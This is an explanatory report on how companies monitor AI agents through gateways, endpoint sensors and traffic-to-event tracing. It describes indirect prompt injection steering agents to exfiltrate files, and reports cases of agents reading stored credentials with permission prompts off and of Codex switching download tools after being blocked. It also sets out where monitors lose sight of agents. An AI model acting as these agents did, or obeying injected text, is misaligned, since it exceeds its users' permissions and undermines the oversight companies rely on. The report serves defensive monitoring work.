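The gateway has every word that the agent sent and a role for each message. But the second message combines text from three people. The employee typed the first sentence, the supplier wrote the invoice, and a colleague entered the order in the spreadsheet. The agent's code joined these into one string without marking where each part begins or ends. "Please quote the order number" could be the employee's instruction to the model or the supplier's note to its customer. In a real prompt with a 50,000-character page, an analyst would face many such sentences. Only the agent's code had the parts separately, so the agent would have to record the source of each part before joining them.

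Agents that use tools usually preserve more structure. In Bolin's example, Codex returns the text of a README file as a separate item, with an ID that links it to the command that read the file. An analyst can tell which command produced the text, but not who wrote the file.

Roles are less reliable, partly because Codex uses the "user" role for more than the typed request. The role of a text can also depend on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, Claude Code with recent models sends some reminders and attachment text as "system" messages in the middle of a conversation. If the provider rejects these, Claude Code resends the same text inside user messages.

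Claude Code also labels each request with a session ID. Requests from a subagent (a helper that Claude Code starts for part of a task) carry the subagent's ID too. Administrators can switch on further labels, which are off by default behind a gateway. One is a random ID for the user's prompt, which lets an analyst group the model calls that followed from it. Another lists the tools that have just run and how long each took. None of these labels identifies who wrote a passage.

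### What the provider adds or removes

A provider can add instructions after the request has left the gateway, as OpenAI's server does with its system message for Codex. OpenAI has also let developers store whole prompts on its servers, so that a request needed only the prompt's ID and some variables, such as the customer name "Acme" and the issue "billing question". A gateway would have logged the ID and variables but none of the stored instructions. OpenAI scheduled this feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move their prompts into their own code.

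The provider can also store an agent's memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes files that several hosted agents can share, so something one agent saved last month may influence another today. Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from, so its record of these memories is better than a gateway's.

Web search leaves a larger gap. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Anthropic's servers run the searches during the model call and give the results to Claude. The reply that passes through the gateway normally includes the search query, the address and title of each page, and up to 150 characters of each passage that Claude cites. The page text is encrypted, and the agent must send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. In newer versions, Claude can filter the results with code before reading them, and developers can then leave the search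 blocks out of the reply. If a page contained an injected instruction, the gateway might have the page's address but not its text, and the page could have changed before anyone checked it.

Token counts can help an analyst notice such additions. If a provider reports far more input tokens than the gateway's copy of the request can account for, the provider has probably added something. In Anthropic's sample response, for example, a search for Claude Shannon's date of birth uses 6,039 input tokens, presumably because the search results count as input.

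The provider may also remove text. Claude Code starts its system prompt with a short block that identifies the software version. When the block arrives unchanged, Anthropic's server removes it before processing, so the gateway's log includes a few words that the model never received.

### When a request carries only the latest part

Some interfaces keep the conversation on the provider's server. In an example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the first request is "Tell me a joke." The second contains only "Explain why this is funny." and the ID of the first response, which the server uses to retrieve the joke.

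Codex now works in much the same way. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Codex had moved most of its traffic from the full resending that Bolin described in January to a mode that keeps one connection open. The agent sends only the new items and the ID of the previous response, and the server holds the rest in memory. Codex sessions in this mode should no longer show the steadily growing uploads that a network monitor might look for. OpenAI made the change for speed, and its *WebSocket mode* reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls finished up to about 40% faster. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same option for its models.

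A gateway that stores every message can rebuild the conversation by following the IDs. This is harder than reading one large request, because a single OpenAI connection can have up to 16 responses in progress at once and one conversation can branch from another. If the gateway missed the start, the company may be able to retrieve it from OpenAI, which saves responses for 30 days by default but has no saved copy if the company has turned storage off. The server can also shorten a long conversation automatically, and the rebuilt version then contains more than the model received.

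### Which agents can a company route through a gateway?

A company can route an agent through a gateway if it can change the address the agent sends model requests to, as it can with Claude Code, Codex and most in-house agents. Anthropic also lets administrators send Claude Desktop's Chat, Cowork and Code sessions to a gateway.

Browser assistants usually depend on their vendor's service. Anthropic lists its Chrome extension alongside features that come with claude.ai plans, and treats the desktop app as a partial exception because administrators can route it through a gateway. In most of the assistants Vekaria and colleagues audited, the vendor's server sends the request to the model, so changing a setting on the laptop can't redirect it. A gateway also receives nothing when an employee uses a personal account on a chatbot's website.

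Even Claude Code bypasses the gateway when it contacts Anthropic for updates or to check that a web domain is safe before fetching a page. Automated jobs can use Anthropic's gateway only on a machine where a developer has already signed in, because signing in requires a person with a browser. Where no developer can approve the sign-in, as on many build servers, Anthropic advises companies to connect the jobs directly to the provider. The gateway's records may therefore omit some agents that run unattended.

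Permitting one product can also allow direct connections from another. To let employees run Cowork on their machines under a claude.ai login, a company has to add Anthropic to Claude Code's list of permitted destinations. Claude Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic then pass the same check.

### How well do filters work at this point?

A gateway can check a prompt before the provider receives it. Data filters look for material such as passwords and customer records, and injection filters look for text intended to direct the model. Agent prompts are difficult for both because they are long and full of code. The filters also often can't tell who wrote each part, which matters because a request to open another file is normal from an employee but suspicious from a web page.

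Short tests may not reveal false alarms. Anthropic warns that a web application firewall, which blocks requests resembling attacks on websites, can accept short test requests but reject real Claude Code sessions, because the longer prompts contain tags that match the firewall's rules. An error rate measured on short messages is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will treat agents, and a company should test the filter on full sessions from its own staff.

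Small error rates also add up over many calls. If a filter wrongly blocks one call in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a task of 100 calls has about a one in ten chance of hitting a false alarm. In practice the errors are not independent, because an agent that resends the whole conversation also resends the passage that caused the alarm. A single mistake can therefore block every later call.

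Anthropic advises operators to "inspect without modifying", because changing a request, for example by blanking out sensitive words, can cause errors. The provider may also reject a conversation if its earlier messages no longer match those that produced the model's saved reasoning. Claude Code stalls if the gateway holds back a reply until it is complete in order to filter it.

Blocking makes most sense for secrets with a fixed format, such as access keys, which rarely belong in a prompt. Injection filters are safer for raising alerts than for blocking, at least until a company knows how often they wrongly flag its own traffic.

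### Should a gateway be the main control?

If a company can route an agent through a gateway, the gateway combines advantages that no network monitor has. It can store the text under the employee's name, stop a request before the provider receives it, and work even when the employee is away from the office. If a laptop can't reach Anthropic's gateway, a signed-in Claude Code session exits after about ten seconds instead of starting without its settings. InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026) describes the appeal of the AWS version as "a single point of control over access, cost, and policy".

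But that control extends only to the tools the company already manages. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones, at 70% against 42%, and 61% of respondents had avoided revealing their use. The survey covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many agents would bypass a gateway, but it does suggest that a gateway's log could look complete while omitting much of employees' AI use.

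Gateways also need maintenance. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an outage of about three hours in February, when Claude Code requests through its gateway to Amazon, Microsoft and Google failed. Claude Code had begun sending header values that those services didn't accept, and the gateway passed them on. An outage like this gives employees a reason to bypass the gateway.

A gateway is a good main control for coding agents and in-house agents if the company locks the address and blocks direct connections to model providers. It usually isn't an option for browser assistants.

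### The invoice example at the gateway

If the vendor of the browser assistant in the invoice example lets the company set the model address, Anthropic's type of gateway would record four calls by a named employee, with token counts and times, but no text.

A gateway that stores complete requests would hold the same four prompts as an inspecting proxy, but no record of the employee's visit to the portal before the agent started. It could also block the fourth call, which would keep the rows about other suppliers from reaching the provider. A data filter might do this if the spreadsheet contained bank details, even though the employee had asked the agent to use that file.

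Suppose the finished comparison includes other suppliers' prices, which the employee didn't ask for, and an analyst finds a sentence in the fourth prompt requesting them. This agent returns each page as a separate tool result, so the analyst could trace the sentence to the supplier's portal. If the agent had joined the page and the employee's request into one string, the gateway would have recorded the same sentence with nothing to show who wrote it.

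## Can endpoint tools tell that an agent is running?

Endpoint software runs on the laptop, so it can link a network connection to a program and a user, even if the company has never connected that program to its AI gateway. It also keeps working when the employee is at home.

### What an endpoint sensor collects

Sysmon is a typical source of endpoint data. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 that writes events to the Windows event log. A company can forward them to its SIEM, the central system in which it collects and searches security logs. Of the events listed in Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, these are the most useful for finding agents:

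- Process creation: the program's full command line, the process that started it, and a hash that identifies the program file.
- Network connections: the process, the addresses and the ports. Sysmon leaves these out by default because there are so many.
- DNS queries: the names that each process looks up, such as a model provider's, even if the traffic that follows is encrypted.
- Changes to files and settings: files that a process creates, overwrites or deletes, and edits to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

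Each process record includes the parent process, so an analyst can reconstruct a process tree. The tree might show that a code editor started Claude Code, which started PowerShell, which started the version-control program git.

EDR products collect similar data and let analysts search it. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents*, for example, documents Defender's table of process-creation events. Many EDR products also keep an inventory of installed software, built from the registry and the disk. Configuration files provide evidence about agents that aren't running. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep lists of their MCP servers in the user's profile folder, so monitoring software that reads these files can identify which outside tools an agent could use. It may miss servers that a developer defined inside a single project.

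Microsoft calls Sysmon's events "observational, not interpretive". They might show that `python.exe` contacted a certain address and then started a command shell, but someone still has to work out whether an AI agent did this.

### What different agents leave behind

To make this easier, Canale and Soulis sorted the evidence on Windows computers into six layers:

- Identity: the program's name, location and publisher.
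- Runtime: its command line, its parent and child processes, and the code libraries it has loaded.
- Network: its connections and the services at the other end.
- Installation: records of installed programs, extensions and packages.
- Configuration: settings, MCP servers and downloaded models.
- History: Windows' own traces of past use, and the dates on an agent's history folders.

They also divided agents and related software into nine classes and judged where each class usually shows up:

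| Class | Examples | Layers with the main evidence | Layers with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation, which is secondary | None |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT desktop app | All except runtime, which is secondary | None |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime, which is secondary | None |
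| Assistants added to code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration | None |
| Software for running models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six | None |
| Agentic browsers and AI extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history | Network |
| Agent frameworks | OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI | Network, installation | Identity, history |
| Home-made agents | A short script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network | Identity, installation, history |
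| Supporting software | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration | History |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run as an extension inside a code editor and start its own MCP servers, for example.

Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. Its process had a recognisable install path, had started two kinds of shell and was connected to Anthropic's API. The disk held two versions of an editor extension, a package, a launcher script, configuration folders, and a history folder that showed when someone had last used Claude Code.

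The other agent was a short Python script that behaved in much the same way. It left evidence in only two layers: a connection to Anthropic's API and a command shell. It had no installer, and its process was called `python.exe`, like any other Python script's. After it stopped, Windows might keep a record that Python had run, but not that an agent had.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

EDR products often catch new malware by its behaviour, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Canale and Soulis argue that a company can't reliably find home-made agents the same way, by looking for any program that talks to a remote service and runs commands.

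They describe what a detector can observe about a running program *p* as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, meaning the shape of its process tree, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. ι(p) is its identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, package or website name, or a provider's address range. Generic names such as `cmd.exe` count as behaviour because many products use the same command shell.

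Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

Any detector *f* that uses only β receives the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector must either miss *a* or wrongly flag *b*.

For example, a script might contact a model provider every five seconds and pass commands to a shell. If its author replaces the provider's address with that of PyPI, the Python package repository, the script behaves the same way but is now ordinary automation.

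Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Its practical importance depends on how much ordinary software is nearly an agent's twin, and a lot of the software on a developer's computer is. For example, npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run commands in a shell.

Endpoint tools also can't tell from a program's behaviour whether the company has approved it. An unapproved agent usually does what its user asked, with the user's permissions, so it may do nothing that looks malicious.

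The researchers concede that the argument has a limit, because timing is also part of behaviour. A model streams its answer in a distinctive rhythm, and an agent often runs its next command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured these patterns might separate real agents from other automation. AgentPrint, which recognised agents from the timing and size of their encrypted traffic, provides some evidence for this. Such a detector still couldn't distinguish an agent from a program that behaved identically, but few ordinary programs may behave exactly like an agent that streams real answers.

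Identity alone isn't enough either, because a connection to a model provider could come from a chat program that never acts on the computer. Agent Detector, an open-source program built by Canale and Soulis, therefore combines the two kinds of evidence. Its main rule for unknown software matches a process that communicates with a model and has a shell or script interpreter as a child or grandchild process.

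This rule misses agents that do all their work inside their own process, such as those that edit files without starting a shell. Agent Detector therefore has other rules, including some for local models and MCP servers, and recognises 39 known tools by their files, names and settings.

### How Agent Detector performed

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop running Windows 11 Home. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most kept a connection open to a real model service and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. Their keys were invalid, so the services refused every request.

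The test also included three AI components that weren't agents on their own, such as an MCP server, and nine benign workloads. Three of the nine were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to services with no AI. Another five were common developer tasks, such as installing packages and building software. The last was a script that inherited a setting containing a model provider's address but never contacted a model.

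The researchers ran every case five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One looked only for the file names of known AI tools. Another flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The broadest applied the same test to all processes. The table counts a case as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs:

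| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for all processes | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, and both missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the laptop, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer as well as Claude Code. The file-name method found the real tools on the laptop but missed all the synthetic agents because none of them used a known product's name.

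Agent Detector's score overstates its reliability. For two of the 12 agents, it succeeded in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents and missed one that connected only occasionally. The timing of the scans caused the difference, not the extra rights. The test also included only nine benign workloads. Even if they were a random sample of what employees run, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in three.

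The researchers had also changed the program after seeing some of the cases. An early version mistook the script with the inherited setting for an agent, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers used shared content-delivery networks. The researchers corrected both faults and reran the test. The results for these five of the 21 agents and benign workloads therefore show that the corrections work, but provide little evidence of how the program would do on new cases.

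The twins were a fair test of the two simple rules, but not of a detector that measures the timing of a model's answers, because the synthetic agents never received any answers.

Agent Detector was also accurate on the AI tools that the laptop's owner actually used. It agreed with a separate inventory script on all nine entries, including three tools that had left folders behind after being removed. But the script read the same kinds of sources, so the comparison tested the program's logic more than its evidence. An earlier version of the program had reported traces of a GitHub tool that wasn't there, because another GitHub product had started using the same folder. Whoever maintains such a catalogue has to update it when products change in this way.

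A scan took 154 milliseconds, so a company could run it far more often than the planned once an hour.

### When the evidence disappears

Windows keeps a table of open connections that lists the process and the numeric address at the other end, but not the name of the service. Agent Detector can identify the service from the address alone if the provider has its own reserved addresses, as Anthropic does. For most other providers, it relies on the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up.

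Canale and Soulis measured how long Agent Detector could identify an open connection. In each of three trials, they opened connections to four providers on shared networks and scanned every 15 seconds. All 12 connections stayed open for the full six minutes, but Agent Detector couldn't identify any of them after 295 seconds. OpenAI's entries last at most a minute, and in one trial Agent Detector never identified the connection to OpenAI.

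Suppose a home-made agent keeps one connection open for several hours and nothing else on the laptop looks up the provider's name. If the DNS cache entry lasts five minutes, an hourly scan has about a one in 12 chance of catching it. OpenAI's entries last at most one minute, so the chance is at most one in 60.

An agent that connects to its model only from time to time is also hard to detect. In one test, an agent called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. Only four of those 15 scans also caught one of the agent's short-lived shells, and without a shell the program can detect only that something is communicating with a model. Agent Detector also missed agents that ran for only a few seconds, worked inside a virtual machine, or reached their model through an unlisted relay.

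These limits mostly affect home-made agents, because a known product leaves files that a scan can find at any time. Many of the limits also come from scanning only once an hour. Sysmon and EDR software record events as they happen, so a company that logs DNS queries would still have the provider's name and the process that looked it up long after the name had left the DNS cache.

Canale and Soulis suggest using this kind of data to flag any process that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell, but they didn't test this rule. It would probably catch many of the short-lived agents that hourly scans miss, but only if the provider is in the catalogue and the program uses Windows' own DNS service. It also wouldn't detect tools that are installed but idle, so a company would need an inventory as well.

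A running process doesn't prove that anyone is using an agent. When run with administrator rights, Agent Detector found two active background services on the laptop, one from Claude Desktop and one from Codex. Both run whether or not anyone opens the application. A company that counted these services as use would overstate how many of its staff work with agents.

### Browser assistants

Agent Detector ignores all network connections from browsers, so it collects no network evidence of browser assistants. Canale and Soulis reasoned that web proxies already cover this traffic, and that reporting every visit to a chatbot would flood the results. Their test didn't include a browser assistant. In the closest case, a Python script controlled a copy of Chrome, and the connection to the model came from Python.

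Lifting the exclusion probably wouldn't help much. The browser contacts Anthropic both when an employee chats with Claude in a tab and when an extension sends Claude the contents of a page. An endpoint sensor would record the same program in both cases, and possibly the same destination. The assistant also reads pages and clicks buttons inside the browser, so it doesn't need to start a shell.

The remaining evidence mostly shows what is installed. An agentic browser such as Comet has its own program file and leaves traces when it runs. To look for an extension, Agent Detector can check the browser's extension folders. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, also includes browser extensions among the AI software it finds on customers' computers. Finding an extension in a folder shows that an employee could have used an assistant, but doesn't show whether they used it.

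Some vendors detect AI in browsers separately from AI elsewhere on the device. According to Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents*, Okta uses its own browser plugin to find AI in browsers and CrowdStrike's endpoint software to find local agents and MCP servers.

### Discovery by product list

Most companies will probably detect local agents with security software they already own. Microsoft added this feature to Defender in 2026. Like Agent Detector, it counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. According to Microsoft, if an employee runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows a single entry.

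Each entry gives the agent's name and version, its process, the device and user, and when Defender first detected it. According to Microsoft, it also lists any MCP servers found and whether the agent is set to approve its own actions without asking the user. The approval setting is useful to know because an agent that never asks can do more damage before anyone notices. Discovery starts automatically on devices that meet the requirements, which include a particular licence and Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. Discovery raises no alerts, but analysts can search the results and write their own rules.

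Defender looks for particular products, and the list has grown quickly. In May, the "Shadow AI" page of Microsoft's admin centre covered only one agent, OpenClaw. In June, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced that Defender could discover more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. By November, the total for Windows was 60 and rising to 65, according to *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), which relays a report by Dark Reading. Microsoft may not have counted the same way each time.

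The preview documentation lists command-line agents, desktop apps, code editors, editor extensions and OpenClaw-style agents, but no browser assistants. The longer list from November may include some.

A product list can't include an agent that the vendor hasn't heard of, or a script that an employee wrote last week. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* makes the first point about lists in general and offers instead a language model that picks out the agents in a company's software inventory. The model could recognise a new product on the day an employee installs it, but it probably wouldn't find the script, which has no entry in the inventory.

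Nobody has published a comparison of Defender and Agent Detector on the same computers. Defender is the easier choice for companies that already have the licence, and it should cover the agents most employees install. Agent Detector can also find some agents that aren't products, if it scans at the right moment. It shows employees a notice when it finds an unapproved agent, while Microsoft's discovery runs without notifying them.

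### The invoice example on the endpoint

Suppose the company in the invoice example has Sysmon with connections and DNS queries switched on, and the browser uses Windows' own DNS service:

| Event | What Sysmon could record |
|---|---|
| Employee opens the link from webmail | The browser looks up the portal's name and connects to it |
| Agent makes its first model call | The browser looks up the model provider's name and connects to it |
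| Agent reads the page | Nothing |
| Agent lists the folder | Nothing |
| Agent opens the spreadsheet | Nothing |
| Agent makes its other three model calls | Nothing new, if the browser reuses the same connection |

Sysmon's file events cover files that a process creates, changes or deletes, so reading `purchases.xlsx` leaves no record. If the employee had double-clicked the spreadsheet instead, Windows would probably have started Excel with the file's name on its command line, and Sysmon would have recorded that command line.

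Desktop mail programs usually open a link by starting the browser with the address on its command line, so Sysmon would record the full address, including the fragment. This employee uses webmail, so the link opens in a browser that is already running, and the address doesn't appear on a new command line.

Agent Detector would report the assistant as installed if its catalogue includes the extension. It would ignore the browser's connection to the model provider, and its shell rule wouldn't apply because the agent never starts a shell. If the assistant reaches the folder through a desktop app that Defender recognises, Defender's inventory would list that app with the names of the employee and the laptop.

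If the employee had instead done the same job with a home-made Python script, Sysmon would show Python looking up the model provider's domain name. Python has no obvious reason to contact a model provider, so an analyst would have good grounds to suspect an agent and could look for the script's location in the command line.

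## Can endpoint tools tell what an agent is doing and why?

EDR software on a developer's laptop records that Claude Code started a command shell, and that the shell printed a file of cloud passwords. The record gives the time, the developer's account, the process tree and the command. It fits at least three explanations:

- The developer asked the agent to find out why a login to the cloud service was failing.
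- The agent read an outside project's documentation, and a sentence in it told the agent to open the file. This would be indirect prompt injection.
- The developer only asked the agent to run some tests. The tests needed a password, and the model decided to look for one.

An agent may open a password file while fixing a login, which is ordinary work, or because it followed an injected instruction, which is an attack. It may also open the file without being asked, in which case nobody meant any harm. The endpoint record is the same in all three cases. Canale and Soulis showed that behaviour alone can't separate an agent from an ordinary program that acts the same way. Here the company already knows that the program is an agent, but it still doesn't know why the agent opened the file.

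*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Uber built to monitor its agents. The paper starts from a gap in EDR tools, which record that an agent wrote a file but not the user's prompt, the model's reasoning or the MCP tools involved.

The gap matters more because agents take many actions per request. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) relays figures from BeyondTrust, which sells a product for controlling agents. Over four weeks, coding agents on its customers' computers requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt, though some of the commands may never have run. The operating system attributes most such actions to the user, even though the user typed none of the commands.

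### What set off Sophos's rules

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from June 2026. Sophos, which sells endpoint security, looked at which of its rules fired on activity that coding agents had started on customers' Windows computers. Some rules block an action, while silent rules only record it. Sophos sorted both kinds by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods:

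| Rank | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential access, 56.2% | Evasion of defences, 38.5% |
| 2 | Execution of code, 28.8% | Command and control (contact with an attacker's server), 34.0% |
| 3 | "Disrupt", 4.1% | Execution of code, 11.1% |

"Disrupt" is Sophos's own category for a protection mode that blocked little-known programs the agents tried to run. None of those programs appeared malicious. The silent rules produce a different mix because agents constantly make network calls, start other processes and write command lines that resemble an attacker's.

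Sophos counted machines instead of events, so a few busy laptops couldn't dominate the results. But it didn't report how many machines it counted, or how many had agents but triggered no rules. Its percentages therefore show the mix of alerts but not how often agents cause them.

The credential rule with the most hits fires when a program decrypts secrets saved by a browser. Sophos traced one such alert to GStack, a popular add-on that lets a coding agent operate a browser. Sophos considers that case almost certainly harmless but thinks the alert was justified.

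In another case that looked worse, Claude Code was running with its permission prompts switched off. It closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Sophos writes that listing the Windows credentials would alone be enough to get an analyst on a call.

OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from the official website with a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use, and Sophos blocked it. The agent tried several variations, then switched to a different built-in tool ten minutes after its first attempt. Sophos blocked that too. Defenders have long treated this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker, because a simple script doesn't change its method when something fails.

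In the last case, Cursor tried to put a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The script's name suggested that it was related to a conversion program, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm what it was for.

Sophos recommends tuning some rules to allow for known agents and leaving others unchanged, because some actions are risky no matter who starts them. It has already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that looked for oddly formatted PowerShell commands, which agents now also write. It lists reading browser credentials, writing to the startup folder and trying one download tool after another among the behaviors that defenders are right to flag.

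The Hacker News, reporting on the analysis, says a company can limit noisy execution rules by the agent's process name, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, but should keep the rules on credentials. The site's reputation is the safest basis for an exception. An exception based on process name or working folder would still apply when the agent follows an injected instruction, because neither changes.

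### Is most of it noise?

A larger study comes from Intezer, which sells software that triages alerts. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found about 73,000 related to AI, or 0.43%. The monthly number of these alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times its starting level. (Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth over six months, but recommends the shorter period because reporting was stable across regions.)

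Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A real exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

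None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. The real attacks Fishbein found were phishing that used AI companies' names as bait, so an attack can be "AI-related" without being caused by an agent.

Much of the alert noise came from ordinary activity. The genuine Claude Desktop installer set off ransomware alerts at several companies. More than half of all "critical" verdicts came from one rule at one customer, where a developer's agent was setting up a command shell.

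The 94.1% figure depends on what reviewers counted as "legitimate". To call an alert noise, a reviewer has to decide that the agent was doing acceptable work, which means judging why it acted. Fishbein says that inspection confirmed the activity was legitimate, but gives little detail on what the reviewers inspected. If an injected instruction had made an agent do something that looked like normal development, the alert might have been counted as noise. The figure is good evidence that old rules fire too often on agents, but weaker evidence that hijacked agents are rare.

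The automated handling of the alerts raises a similar concern. Only 5.4% of them went to a person. Intezer's platform judged 79.8% benign but closed 81.7% without showing them to an analyst, so it closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, that it had rated suspicious or malicious.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Sophos's report presents its protections as working as designed, and a flood of false alarms gives customers a reason to buy Intezer's triage. Even so, they agree about which actions deserve attention. When an agent copies every password in a Mac's keychain to a file just to read one token, Intezer calls it a security risk rather than noise, and Sophos would presumably want to block it.

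Fishbein advises analysts to establish first whether the agent or the user performed an action. Running agents in a container or virtual machine makes this easier and limits what they can access. But Agent Detector's failure to find agents inside a virtual machine suggests that monitoring software on the laptop may then record less of what they do. A company that isolates its agents therefore needs monitoring inside the container or virtual machine too.

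### Is ordinary EDR "flying blind"?

In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), Corde, SentinelOne's product chief, said that agents sit inside their own platforms, so "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs". SentinelOne had announced a product for monitoring agents about a week before the interview.

Sophos's results and a case from Elastic, another seller of endpoint security, contradict this as a general claim. On 23 July 2026, Elastic's software recorded the actions of shells that Claude Code had started on a developer's Mac. The shells sent a username and password to a web address published by a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. They then retrieved spending figures, opened a second tunnel, and installed background jobs to keep the connection running after a restart. This activity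 triggered several of Elastic's standard rules.

Elastic still couldn't tell what had happened. The records were consistent with the developer asking the agent to make a private dashboard available from elsewhere and check that it worked, but also with someone using the agent to gain lasting access to the laptop. Elastic advises analysts to write down both explanations when the evidence supports both, and not to close such alerts just because a trusted agent started the process. The session's transcript might have shown which explanation was right, but Elastic doesn't report having one.

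Corde's claim is therefore too broad. Ordinary endpoint tools can record the commands, connections and file changes that an agent causes outside its own process. They generally don't record the prompt, the model's reasoning, or work the agent does inside that process. Claude's models run on servers, which is why their traffic can be captured. Corde instead described Claude on a laptop as a virtual machine with the model effectively embedded in it.

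### Linking model traffic to system events

One way to recover the reason for an action is to record the agent's conversation with the model on the machine where the action happens. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Linux tool that does this using eBPF, a way of running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

AgentSight copies text just before the agent's encryption library encrypts it and just after the library decrypts a reply. This needs no proxy, so certificate pinning shouldn't prevent it. AgentSight also records when the agent or any process it started runs a program, opens a file or makes a connection. It then uses three clues to match the model's replies to these events:

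- Ancestry: the process that acted descends from the agent.
- Timing: the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply.
- Content: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

A second language model checks the combined record for behaviour that doesn't fit the task. In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The demonstration covered only one attack, which the researchers had designed, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

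Such a record would help a great deal with the password file in the opening example. The analyst could check whether the developer's request or the project's documentation mentioned the file. If neither did, the model probably decided to open it by itself. If both did, the analyst would still have to guess which passage led the model to open it, even with a record of everything the laptop had sent.

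AgentSight also loses track of delayed actions. If an agent schedules a script to run an hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script, so its process doesn't descend from the agent and falls far outside the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange with the model. The label passes from a labelled process to any file it writes, and from that file to any process that later opens it.

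Bao and colleagues tested two cases. In the first, they traced a scheduled script to the exchange that had created it. In the second, they traced a command to an instruction that an earlier session had saved in a shared file. An agent that stores its own notes could carry an instruction into a later session in the same way, even without an attacker.

The following table shows how much longer Claude Code took to finish three tasks with each tool running:

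| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

These averages come from only three or five runs of each task. The computer compiled a program slightly faster with AgentLoupe running and its labelling switched off than with no monitoring. That must be chance, so small differences in the table mean little. Most users would barely notice an 8% delay, which added eight seconds to a 100-second task.

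The larger uncertainty is how accurate the labels are. They can spread too far and connect an exchange to files it had little to do with, or they can miss a real connection. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often either error happens. AgentLoupe also caps each piece of captured traffic at roughly 128 kilobytes and marks any it cuts short, so it may lose part of a very long prompt.

Both tools run on Linux, while many office laptops run Windows or macOS. Vendors advertise similar capabilities in commercial products. Corde says SentinelOne's product connects the first prompt to every action that follows, and BeyondTrust sells a product for Windows and macOS that is meant to separate the agent's actions from the user's. Neither claim comes with published error rates.

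### Transcripts left on the device

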